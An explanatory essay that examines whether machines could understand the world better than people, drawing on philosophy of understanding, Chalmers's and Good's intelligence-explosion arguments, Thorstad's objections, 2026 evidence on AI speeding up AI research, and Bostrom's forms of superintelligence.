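# Could machines come to understand the world better than people do? The superintelligence arguments examined

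## What would it mean for a machine to understand the world better than people do?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of intelligence far beyond that of the most gifted people. The British mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in 1965, and the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark have since done much to develop the idea. All four hold that artificial systems could eventually outdo people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. This claim usually comes with a second, that such systems would understand the world better than any person does. Judging the second claim requires knowing both what machines can do and what understanding is. Philosophers long neglected understanding and returned to it in earnest only near the end of the twentieth century.

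### Knowing, predicting and understanding

A person can know that it is raining by opening her eyes, without knowing why it rains or when it will stop. Understanding takes more work than this kind of knowledge, and it concerns connected things rather than separate facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) traces this contrast to Plato and Aristotle. Even knowing a cause can fall short of understanding. Suppose someone learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard expects her to keep asking questions until she sees how the moon's pull moves the water.

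Prediction is another separate achievement. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) illustrates this with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets with unprecedented precision but could not predict them. Johannes Kepler found three laws in Brahe's records that let him predict Venus's position to within a small fraction of a degree, but he could not explain why the planets followed those laws. Isaac Newton could, and his laws of motion and gravitation also covered moons and comets. Queloz and Beckmann treat the sequence as one of increasing depth, in which Kepler already understood something and Newton understood more.

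Philosophers disagree about how understanding differs from mere knowledge. For Jonathan Kvanvig, understanding is a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information. He allows that a reader could come to understand a period of history from a book full of errors if her misreadings happened to turn every error into a truth. Pritchard and others reject this and insist that the grasp must come from a reliable source. Catherine Elgin stresses the ability to handle new cases, like a mechanic who makes sense of an engine he has never seen. She also argues that useful falsehoods can contribute to understanding, as the ideal gas law helps people understand gases even though it leaves out the attraction between molecules. Kareem Khalifa replies that the falsehoods themselves contribute nothing to that understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding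 in Epistemology* devotes a section to the dispute over whether understanding must be true.

Henk de Regt has proposed something closer to a test. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026) restates his view that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a consistent explanation of it that fits the evidence and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to them if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. An astrophysicist passes this test if she can picture how a simulated star will evolve before the program has finished running. De Regt and colleagues offer the test as a sufficient sign of intelligibility, useful mainly in the physical sciences. They also make intelligibility relative to the skills and background of whoever uses the theory, so a theory could be intelligible to one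 group of scientists and opaque to another.

Could one of those groups consist of machines? *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) applies de Regt's criteria to science done with the help of AI and, ultimately, to artificial scientists. The criteria are hard to apply to machines because foreseeing a result without calculating it is a good sign of insight in people, who calculate slowly. Computers calculate exactly and quickly, so it is unclear which of their abilities would be a comparable sign of insight.

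Most of these writers agree to set aside the feeling of understanding. De Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often believe they know how a helicopter gets its lift when they are badly wrong. People and machines therefore have to be compared by what they can do. A workable definition is that understanding something means grasping why it is as it is and how its parts depend on one another, well enough to explain, predict and act in new cases.

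### Understanding as compression

Researchers in information theory and machine learning have approached the subject from another side. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin put their view in three words: "comprehension is compression". Nobody needs to store a long string of the form ABABAB letter by letter, because the rule "repeat AB" regenerates it. More generally, let D be a set of observations, M a model of them, and L the length of a description in bits. The model compresses the data when

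L(M) + L(D | M) < L(D)

Here L(M) is the length of the stored model, and L(D | M) is the length of the record of whatever the model failed to predict. An outcome to which the model gave probability P adds −log P to that record, so the less likely the outcome, the more it adds. Better predictions therefore make the description shorter.

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld proposes that one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. He recalls a fellow student who memorised an entire logic proof to save time in an exam. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers only the plan of the proof and some general methods, and rebuilds the rest.

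Queloz and Beckmann accept that compression and understanding are connected but deny that they are the same. A stenographer could shorten Brahe's catalogue by copying it in shorthand without learning anything about the heavens. Shorthand exploits regularities in the notation, whereas Kepler exploited regularities in the planets' motions. The same doubt applies to language models, which learn by predicting the next word. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, has argued that predicting well enough requires a grasp of the reality behind the text. In his example, a system has to have followed the plot of a detective story to name the culprit at the end. Queloz and Beckmann answer that one must still ask whether a given system has compressed the world or only the words. Experiments on current models bear on this question.

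The two theories also differ over very large models. Wilkenfeld ties understanding to human capacities, and argues that a mental state too complicated for a person to hold cannot be what we credit her with when we say she understands. Queloz and Beckmann explain the brevity of human theories partly by social life, since people must show others that they understand and must be able to teach. In their formula, a good model minimises

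L(D<sub>future</sub> | M) + λL(M)

where λ sets how much simplicity counts against accuracy. Training for accuracy alone puts little pressure on the size of the model. The likely result is what they call opaque understanding, meaning high predictive power in a form too complex to communicate. They grade depth of understanding by compactness, accuracy and range together. A machine could therefore be ahead of people in accuracy and range and behind them in compactness, and in that case "better" has no single answer.

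### The chess endgame table

Chess endgames are a clear example of perfect performance without explanation. An endgame table, or tablebase, covers every position that can arise with a given small set of pieces. A program builds it backwards, starting from the checkmates and marking the positions from which a player can force them. Each placement of the pieces has its own index number, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Endgame Tablebases*, and a chess program that reaches such a position can look up the outcome and the best move. *Road to Perfection* (2021) reports that public tables covered endgames of up to seven pieces by 2021, while chess as a whole remained unsolved.

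No grandmaster can match the table within its range. But a player who looks up why a rook move wins will find only that it leads to another won position, and so on until mate. The table contains no principle, such as "keep the enemy king cut off", that she could use in a position with eight pieces. If the rules changed slightly, say by forbidding promotion to a queen, programmers would have to recompute the affected tables, whereas a good player would adapt what she knew. Programmers can compress the files, but this shortens the entries without explaining them, as the stenographer's shorthand does with the catalogue.

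People have since extracted explanations from the tables. The grandmaster John Nunn analysed over twenty types of endgame in three books between 1992 and 1995, and *Endgames and NNs* (1998) reports that he was confident players would continue to get explanations "in more human friendly terms". Making machine knowledge intelligible was an old concern in artificial intelligence. Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, added the aim of making information intelligible to the user to machine learning's usual aims of making it more accurate, more plentiful, cheaper and faster. Other researchers used chess endgames to study whether a machine could form concepts in domains too complex for any human expert, and then teach those concepts to the experts.

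The table shows that a system can produce flawless results over a fixed range without any understanding. But it is an extreme case, and one should be careful about generalising from it. A neural network that has learned chess has no entry for each position, so it has to generalise. *Road to Perfection* uses the tables to check the answers of one such program, Leela Chess Zero.

### Performance in Bostrom's definition

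In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect whose "cognitive performance" is far above the human level in "virtually all domains of interest". This definition is based on performance and does not require the system to grasp why its answers are right. Some philosophers would accept that omission. Robert Brandom equates understanding with practical mastery, and Philipp Koralus holds that competence is the part of understanding worth caring about. Queloz and Beckmann object that competence concerns what an agent succeeds in doing, while understanding concerns how its mind is organised. Two students may both get perfect marks, one through insight and the other through rote learning, but the difference will matter when they meet an unfamiliar problem.

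The breadth of Bostrom's definition makes up for some of this. Nobody could list every case in medicine or physics in advance, so a system that beat people in virtually all domains of interest would have to handle cases it had never met. Those domains also include explaining things and building theories. Such a system would presumably show most of the signs that Queloz and Beckmann list as evidence of understanding: principled explanations, accurate predictions, success on hard cases, sound answers to "what if" questions, and errors that follow a pattern. They caution that these signs work because human beings, at least, find it difficult to produce them all without a real model of the subject. The inference from these signs to understanding is less secure for machines, though it still has some value. The converse does not follow, since a system could understand one field better than anyone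 and still fall far short of superintelligence.

### Searle's objection

Some philosophers would deny that any amount of such evidence is enough. In 1980 John Searle asked his readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the characters against the rules, copies out the characters they prescribe, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding any of it. Searle argued that a computer likewise only manipulates symbols by their shape, so running a program can never by itself amount to understanding.

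Functionalists reply that any understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and records. The man is one component of it, as a neuron is one component of a brain. On this view, understanding depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Functionalists respond that he would then be running a second system alongside his own mind, and that his failure to understand Chinese would not show whether that system understood it.

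Wilkenfeld likens his exam-cramming student to someone in Searle's room. The student fails in an ordinary way, because he cannot reconstruct a missing step. A rule book that worked like an endgame table would have the same defect. A rule book that could handle new questions on unfamiliar subjects would need to contain something like a model of those subjects. A functionalist would count this as understanding, while Searle would not. No test of behaviour can settle their disagreement, because Searle grants from the start that the room behaves as if it understands.

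Much of the argument about superintelligence doesn't depend on this dispute. It concerns what systems do and what people can take in: whether machines can design better machines, whether a machine's proof is correct, whether people can follow it, and whether better prediction would bring power. A reader who sides with Searle can replace "understands" with "performs as if it understood" and discuss these questions in the same way. The dispute does affect questions about the machine itself, such as whether it could appreciate a moral reason or only act in line with one. It also affects what we can say if a machine produces a correct theory that no person can follow. A functionalist could say that the machine now understands the world better than people do, while Searle would have to say that nobody understands it any better than before.

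### More, not yet, and never

People who say that machines will understand the world better than people do may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

People who predict that machines will understand the world better than people do may mean that machines will understand the same sort of thing experts do, but across many fields, or in an afternoon instead of a year. One could test this by giving machines and experts the same unfamiliar problems, comparing their accuracy and time, and checking that the experts can readily follow the machines' explanations. Wang (2025), in *Reflections on "Can AI Understand Our Universe?"*, suggests that systems may already be ahead in some domains, and cites the search through millions of genetic variables for the causes of disease, which could take human scientists decades. But doing that task quickly does not in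 itself amount to understanding. Wang himself describes a child who infers from repetition that rain wets the ground, which is pattern matching. Asking whether the ground would have stayed dry without the rain begins to test for deeper understanding.

A stronger claim is that there is a gap in practice, meaning that a machine understands something people do not yet understand but could, given explanation, tools and time. Evidence for this would have to show that the system has more than a lookup table. Success in new cases, explanations that work, or an inspection of its internals that finds a model of the subject could show this. The evidence would also have to show that competent people are unable to follow at first but later learn to. How long this takes is uncertain. Myles Burnyeat doubted that a speaker can pass on understanding just by expressing it, as one can pass on the time of a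 train. Stephen Grimm points out that the single word "traffic" can make a listener understand at once why someone is late, provided the listener already has the concepts. If Grimm is right, most of the effort of closing a gap in practice goes into teaching people concepts they lack.

The strongest claim is that there is a gap in principle, meaning that a machine understands something humans could never grasp with any explanation, tool or amount of time. Repeated human failure to understand cannot establish this, because the gap might exist only in practice and nobody has closed it yet. A single successful explanation, however, would refute the claim in that case. The claim therefore needs an argument about the limits of human minds, such as the thesis of cognitive closure, which holds that a mind may be unable to form the concepts needed to understand certain truths.

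A machine could understand a subject that people could not, even in principle, only if the subject had no short version that a person could hold in mind and no way of working through the long version in parts. A subject's complexity isn't enough to show this. Nobody tracks the molecules in a gas, yet people understand heat through statistical mechanics because, as Wilkenfeld says, they hold a few general principles and can recover details when they need them. Dependence on computers isn't enough either. On his account, a scientist whose computer has just frozen still understands her subject if she knows what kind of result to expect and how to obtain it, though someone who knows only which button to press understands very little. If a machine's understanding were opaque to people, that would be weak evidence that such a subject exists, since a system trained only for accuracy may end up with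 a large model even where a small one would do.

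## How does the argument run from human-level to superhuman intelligence?

The best-known argument that machines will overtake people is about machines designing machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

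Good's argument takes up only a few sentences. Much of his paper deals with how the brain might store meanings and memories, because he thought nobody could design such a machine without understanding more about the human brain, human thought or both. His definition of the machine does not prove that anyone can build it. Even if a machine could design a better one, the argument does not establish how much better it would be or how long the improvements would continue.

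In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He observed that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can adapt much faster by modeling the world in their heads. He argued that minds greater than ours would speed up progress again, including progress in making still greater minds. Vinge held that no existing model of reality would be good enough to predict events beyond that point, which he called the singularity.

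That last claim is more plausible for details than for outcomes. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, or she would play as well as he does, but she can predict that she will lose. Similarly, people might have no idea how a superhuman system would cure a disease but still be able to predict that it would probably succeed.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt Good's reasoning so that critics could say exactly which step they reject. He writes AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ for one at least as far beyond that person as she is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

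1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Here, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise holds only if there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's word for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a decision by people or the machines to go no further. He thinks the most likely obstacle is deliberate prevention or a lack of motivation. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone to avoid Searle's objection.

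Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, a system of parts that obey laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that no computer could do this. Chalmers replies that both their views allow that the brain could be some other kind of mechanism, and that his argument does not require the artificial version to be an ordinary computer. An opponent would have to hold that something in the brain is not mechanical at all. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for a dualism that strong.

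Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. This argument is weaker than it looks because, as he admits, evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck. We can't infer how much from our own existence, since we could only find ourselves on a planet where evolution had succeeded, however unlikely that was.

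The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Brain emulation isn't either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain itself. Machine learning is a better candidate. If a learning algorithm produced a human-level system, its designers could presumably improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Bostrom has since listed other advantages that a digital mind would have. An opponent could reject the premise by saying that human intelligence is already near the maximum, or that our ability to create intelligence stops at exactly our own level, but either would be a remarkable coincidence.

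Good's explosion comes in with the third premise. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than they are, and it builds one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 generations the machines are over a hundred times more intelligent than people. This assumes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. He also considers the possibility that returns diminish, so that a gain of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21% above its starting point, so there would be machines somewhat more intelligent than any person, but no AI++.

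Chalmers expects returns to grow instead. He says small differences in design ability among people seem to produce very large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

### From designing machines to understanding the world

Machines might become ever better at designing AI without coming to understand medicine, politics or the early universe. Chalmers recognized this and restated the argument without relying on a general notion of intelligence. His version requires two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it. H is a capacity that people care about and that G tracks, meaning that for any level of H, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. If both conditions hold, H will explode along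 with G unless a defeater intervenes. Chalmers suggests programming ability for G and some particular reasoning ability for H. For the question of whether machines will understand the world better than people do, H is understanding, and the most important premise is that G tracks it.

The best evidence for general intelligence is the human brain, which works well far outside the conditions that shaped it. François Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that no such thing exists, citing a theorem that no problem-solving method does better than the rest across all possible problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that the actual world is much more orderly than a random possible one. People can learn from experience on the Moon because it has enough in common with the Earth at a deep level. A system that became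 better at finding such regularities should improve at many subjects at once.

But good design doesn't have to depend on understanding. Natural selection understands nothing, yet on Chalmers's own account it produced human intelligence. A program that ran millions of trials and kept whichever AI system scored best might likewise be a superb designer without understanding anything. Chalmers allows for this, since he says the designer doesn't need to have H itself as long as it can create systems that do.

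That reply works only if the designer can tell whether its products understand the subject. In programming and mathematics, it often can. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that checking an answer in these fields is easier than finding it, so an AI can generate many problems, keep those whose answers check out, and use them to train later models. A theory about the causes of a war, or of a disease that takes decades to develop, has to be tested against evidence from the world, and a better designer of AI doesn't automatically have more of that evidence. The argument therefore gives better grounds for expecting machines to surpass people in mathematics than in history.

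*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in an economic model, between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities need to feed back into further improvement, so AI could rapidly get better at improving AI while its broader abilities rose slowly. Narrow gains might also spill over into broad ones. For instance, a system built to raise benchmark scores could discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help in almost every field. The strength of these correlations is still what Chalmers called "a substantive open question".

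### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts that an intelligence explosion would follow, in which machine intelligence kept accelerating until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He argues that this is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders need to provide extraordinary evidence.

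One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that each fish is harder to catch than the last. In the 1950s American regulators approved over forty drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Computer chips kept improving at the rate known as Moore's law between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, and the industry made up the difference with more money and more researchers. Thorstad thinks machines would run into the same trouble, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

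He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but could not speed up the rest, the whole process would run at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physical limits also constrain progress, since the transistors in the best circuits are already only about ten times the width of an atom. Tegmark argues, however, that physics still leaves a great deal of room for improvement. Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

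This last argument depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply the odds in a player's favour by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers had already warned that an argument for explosive growth can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail when that measure is rescaled.

The fishing argument is harder to answer. Chips kept improving while research productivity collapsed because research effort grew fast enough to compensate. Machines that do research can add to that effort when people copy them or run them faster, but whether they could add enough is a quantitative question. Chalmers makes a more limited reply, that a modest rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can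 do, two of Cunningham's group examine possible bottlenecks in data, computing power and experiments. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they conclude that nobody can rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, though they do not predict one.

Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example succeeds. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so his case is weak evidence about later returns. Many of his contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. If so, intelligence and skill at designing computers don't always go together even in people, which is a reason to doubt that they must in machines.

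Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people know now. He is arguing against the claim that growth will continue over many orders of magnitude.

### Growth with and without an explosion

A simple model separates these two cases. Let I be a machine's intelligence, with I = 1 at the human level, and suppose that the machine improves itself at the rate

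dI/dt = c·I<sup>p</sup>

The constant c sets the overall speed. The exponent p measures how strongly greater intelligence speeds up further improvement, once one has allowed for ideas becoming harder to find. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls this kind of return the key issue in the whole debate. Starting from I = 1, the solution is

I(t) = [1 + (1 − p)ct]<sup>1/(1 − p)</sup>

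or e<sup>ct</sup> when p = 1. With c = 0.5 a year, the results are as follows.

| p | Intelligence after four years | Time to reach 100 times the human level |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | about 2.2 | 9,999 years |
| 0.5 | 4 | 36 years |
| 1 | about 7.4 | about 9 years |
| 2 | diverges after two years | just under 2 years |

The case p = 2 corresponds to an argument that Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose machines need two years to double the speed of the processors they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Real processes of this kind reach a limit before that point. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which hyperbolic growth, the kind that p = 2 produces, made the world's population infinite by 2026.

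When p = 1, growth is exponential, which need not be fast. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. When p = 0.5, the percentage growth rate falls every year, yet the machine reaches four times the human level after four years. Even at p = −1, where every gain makes the next one slower, the machine passes the human level immediately and reaches twice that level in three years. A machine can therefore exceed the human level without an intelligence explosion. The time needed to reach a hundred times the human level, however, ranges from two years to ten thousand, depending on the value of p, which nobody knows.

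The model starts with a machine that has already reached the human level and can improve itself, so it doesn't support Chalmers's first premise. It sets no upper limit on intelligence and keeps p and c fixed, which ignores possible shortages of chips and electricity. It therefore leaves out Chalmers's case in which each gain is half the previous one and growth levels off. The value of c is illustrative, and halving it would double every time in the table. It is also unclear what "four times human intelligence" means, and on a logarithmic scale the exponential curve would be a straight line. The largest assumption is that one number can represent every ability. A machine that was four times better than people at improving algorithms might be no better than they are at anything else.

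### Evidence from 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial share of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from copying short snippets of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. This alone does not establish a feedback loop of the kind Good had in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that improvements from one cycle have to add to the capacity for further improvement, and that AI doing more of the work does not show that they do.

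Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Progress slows down if the total feedback is below 1, stays exponential at exactly 1, and accelerates by itself above 1, as in the simple model. In their version the feedback is the product of three quantities:

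- how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort, which they put at about 1 because both roughly tripled each year
- how much research effort rises with AI capability, for which they have almost no direct evidence
- how much capability rises with better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks

For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

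They then roughly estimated the productivity gain per point so far. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which works out to only 2% to 4% a point. At that rate, the loop would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger to sustain itself.

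Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, arrives at a similar range in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, where he estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes his reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, returns diminish, faster progress needs exponentially more computing power and money, and progress shows no sign yet of accelerating.

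A direct test by METR supports the same conclusion. Contributors to a public contest had cut the time needed to train a small language model by a factor of 33 in 82 steps. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each further 1% gain in speed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and AI agents have so far made only small contributions. But this is one task at a late stage, after the easy improvements had been made.

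Evidence from inside Anthropic is more favourable to an explosion. Noahpinion quotes a METR report which found that AI progress at the company sped up in late 2025, and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, writes that Anthropic has acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. METR relied on Anthropic's own capability index and on unpublished data, so outsiders cannot check its analysis. The analysis is also compatible with Cunningham's result, because AI can speed up research even while the feedback stays below 1.

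The feedback may be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, in which a Claude model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They expect it would come sooner in narrow capabilities such as software and mathematics, where machines can easily verify results, than in broad ones.

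## Why does Bostrom hold that machine minds could outgrow ours?

The intelligence explosion argument concerns how machines might improve, but it leaves open how much more intelligent than people they could become. Bostrom addresses that question in the third chapter of *Superintelligence*, where he compares brains with computers and argues that machines have so many advantages that they could eventually far surpass us. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that biological brains are unlikely to be the final stage of intelligence, but that he had no strong opinion about how long it would take to develop human-level machines.

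Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any current system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Only a quality superintelligence might understand something people never could.

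### Thinking faster

The simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom as saying that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and that at a million times human speed it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The second figure is roughly right, since eight hours multiplied by a million is eight million hours, or about 900 years of thinking without a break. A person who worked eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 4,000 years to work that many hours.

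Events in the outside world would seem very slow to a mind that ran much faster than ours. Bostrom imagines one that runs at 10,000 times human speed and watches a friend's teacup fall for several hours. Several hours is an exaggeration, since a cup falls a metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like 75 minutes. Long-distance communication would also seem slow. Light takes about 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which would seem like eighteen and a half hours at a million times human speed. Bostrom therefore expects fast minds to prefer digital work and to settle close together, perhaps in the same building.

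Slow processes in the world also limit what a fast mind can learn. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, points out that doctors have to follow patients for years to find out everything a drug does. Faster thinking does not shorten that wait, so it is a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes.

Prediction also has limits. If small errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a million times more precise would extend the forecast by only about forty days, because twenty doublings would make the errors about a million times larger. Thinking faster would not make the measurements more precise.

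A speed superintelligence would still be far ahead of people in mathematics, programming and other subjects that depend mostly on thought, but people could understand any particular theory it produced. By definition, the machine thinks as people do, only faster, so a person could take every step in its reasoning and form every concept it uses. If it spent 900 years finding a theory, nobody could retrace the whole search, but nobody would need to, because most of a search consists of dead ends. Students learn in a year what took physicists centuries to discover. If the theory were too long for one person to read in a lifetime, people could divide it up, as mathematicians have done with proofs that run to thousands of pages. The gap might never close in practice, since the machine would produce new theories faster than people could learn the old ones.

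### Many minds together

Firms, universities and countries already solve problems that no individual could. According to Bostrom, they do best when people can split a problem into parts and check each part separately, as when engineers build a space shuttle. To count as a collective superintelligence, a group would have to be enormously better than any existing organisation, and he says a 50% increase in the world's population would fall far short. He imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once, and Bostrom expects new ideas would come extremely fast.

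In *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a reader disputes this. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700, and ancient Athens had perhaps a few hundred intellectuals, yet they produced Newton and Aristotle. By the reader's count, which is unpublished and deserves little weight, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The reader blames the way science is organised. Scientists can read only so many papers, so most new work goes unnoticed however many people produce it. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and that Europe and Athens are biased examples because the reader chose them for producing Newton and Aristotle. On either explanation, MegaEarth would discover far less than a million times as much as we do.

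It is also unclear who on MegaEarth would do the understanding, since nobody there could grasp more than a human can. No single engineer knows every part of a space shuttle, and thousands of people might likewise each understand one part of a theory while nobody understood how the parts depended on one another. Bostrom also argues that a vast and efficient organisation could invent almost anything and still lack wisdom, by which he means getting the important things roughly right. It could, for example, fail to guard against its own destruction. He adds that if the members of a collective became closely enough connected, they might eventually form a single mind, which could be a quality superintelligence.

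People working together are already far more capable than any individual. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* observes that Wal-Mart and South Korea have more general problem-solving power than any living person. A machine could therefore understand more than any single person but less than humanity as a whole. For this reason, Bostrom uses two baselines: a typical adult with access to modern information and tools, and the combined ability of all humanity.

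### Could each form build the others?

Bostrom claims that any of the three forms of superintelligence could, over time, develop the technology to create the other two. He says they therefore have the same "indirect reach", which humanity shares if we can eventually build any of them. They differ in direct reach, meaning the problems each can solve as it is. Speed helps most with long sequences of steps that each depend on the one before. Having many minds helps with tasks that can be divided or that benefit from many perspectives. Bostrom thinks quality is the most powerful. He doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote by himself.

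Bostrom's claim that a speed superintelligence could build a quality superintelligence needs more support than he gives it. A fast mind that thinks as we do could design a better mind only if human ways of thinking are good enough for the job. But it might not have to understand its design if it worked by trial and error, as natural selection did, and it might then build a mind whose reasoning neither it nor we could follow.

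### What better hardware would provide

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces Bostrom's list of machines' advantages over brains. He finds the hardware advantages, some of which are quantified, easiest to appreciate.

| | Brain | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of components | about 200 Hz at peak | about 2 GHz | 10 million |
| Speed of signals | at most 120 m/s | 300,000,000 m/s | 2.5 million |
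| Largest volume that a signal can cross and recross in 10 milliseconds | 0.11 m³ | 6.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> m³ | over 10<sup>18</sup> |

The first ratio, ten million to one, overstates how much faster a machine would think, because a neuron does more when it fires than a processor does in one cycle. If a processor needed 10,000 cycles to reproduce one firing, and each simulated neuron had its own processor, the advantage would shrink to a factor of a thousand. Brains also make up for their slow components by using billions of them at once, but they are at a disadvantage in tasks that have to proceed one step at a time. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second takes not much more than a hundred steps in sequence.

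Signal speed limits how large a brain or machine can be if its parts are to communicate quickly. A nerve signal travels at most 1.2 metres in 10 milliseconds, so a spherical brain that it can cross and return through in that time can be at most 0.6 metres wide, with a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom assumes that a machine's signals travel at 70% of the speed of light, which allows a sphere about 1,000 kilometres wide, the size of a dwarf planet. Nobody is about to build a machine that large, but the calculation shows that faster signals leave machines far more room to grow. Greater size doesn't guarantee greater intelligence, though, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times as large as ours.

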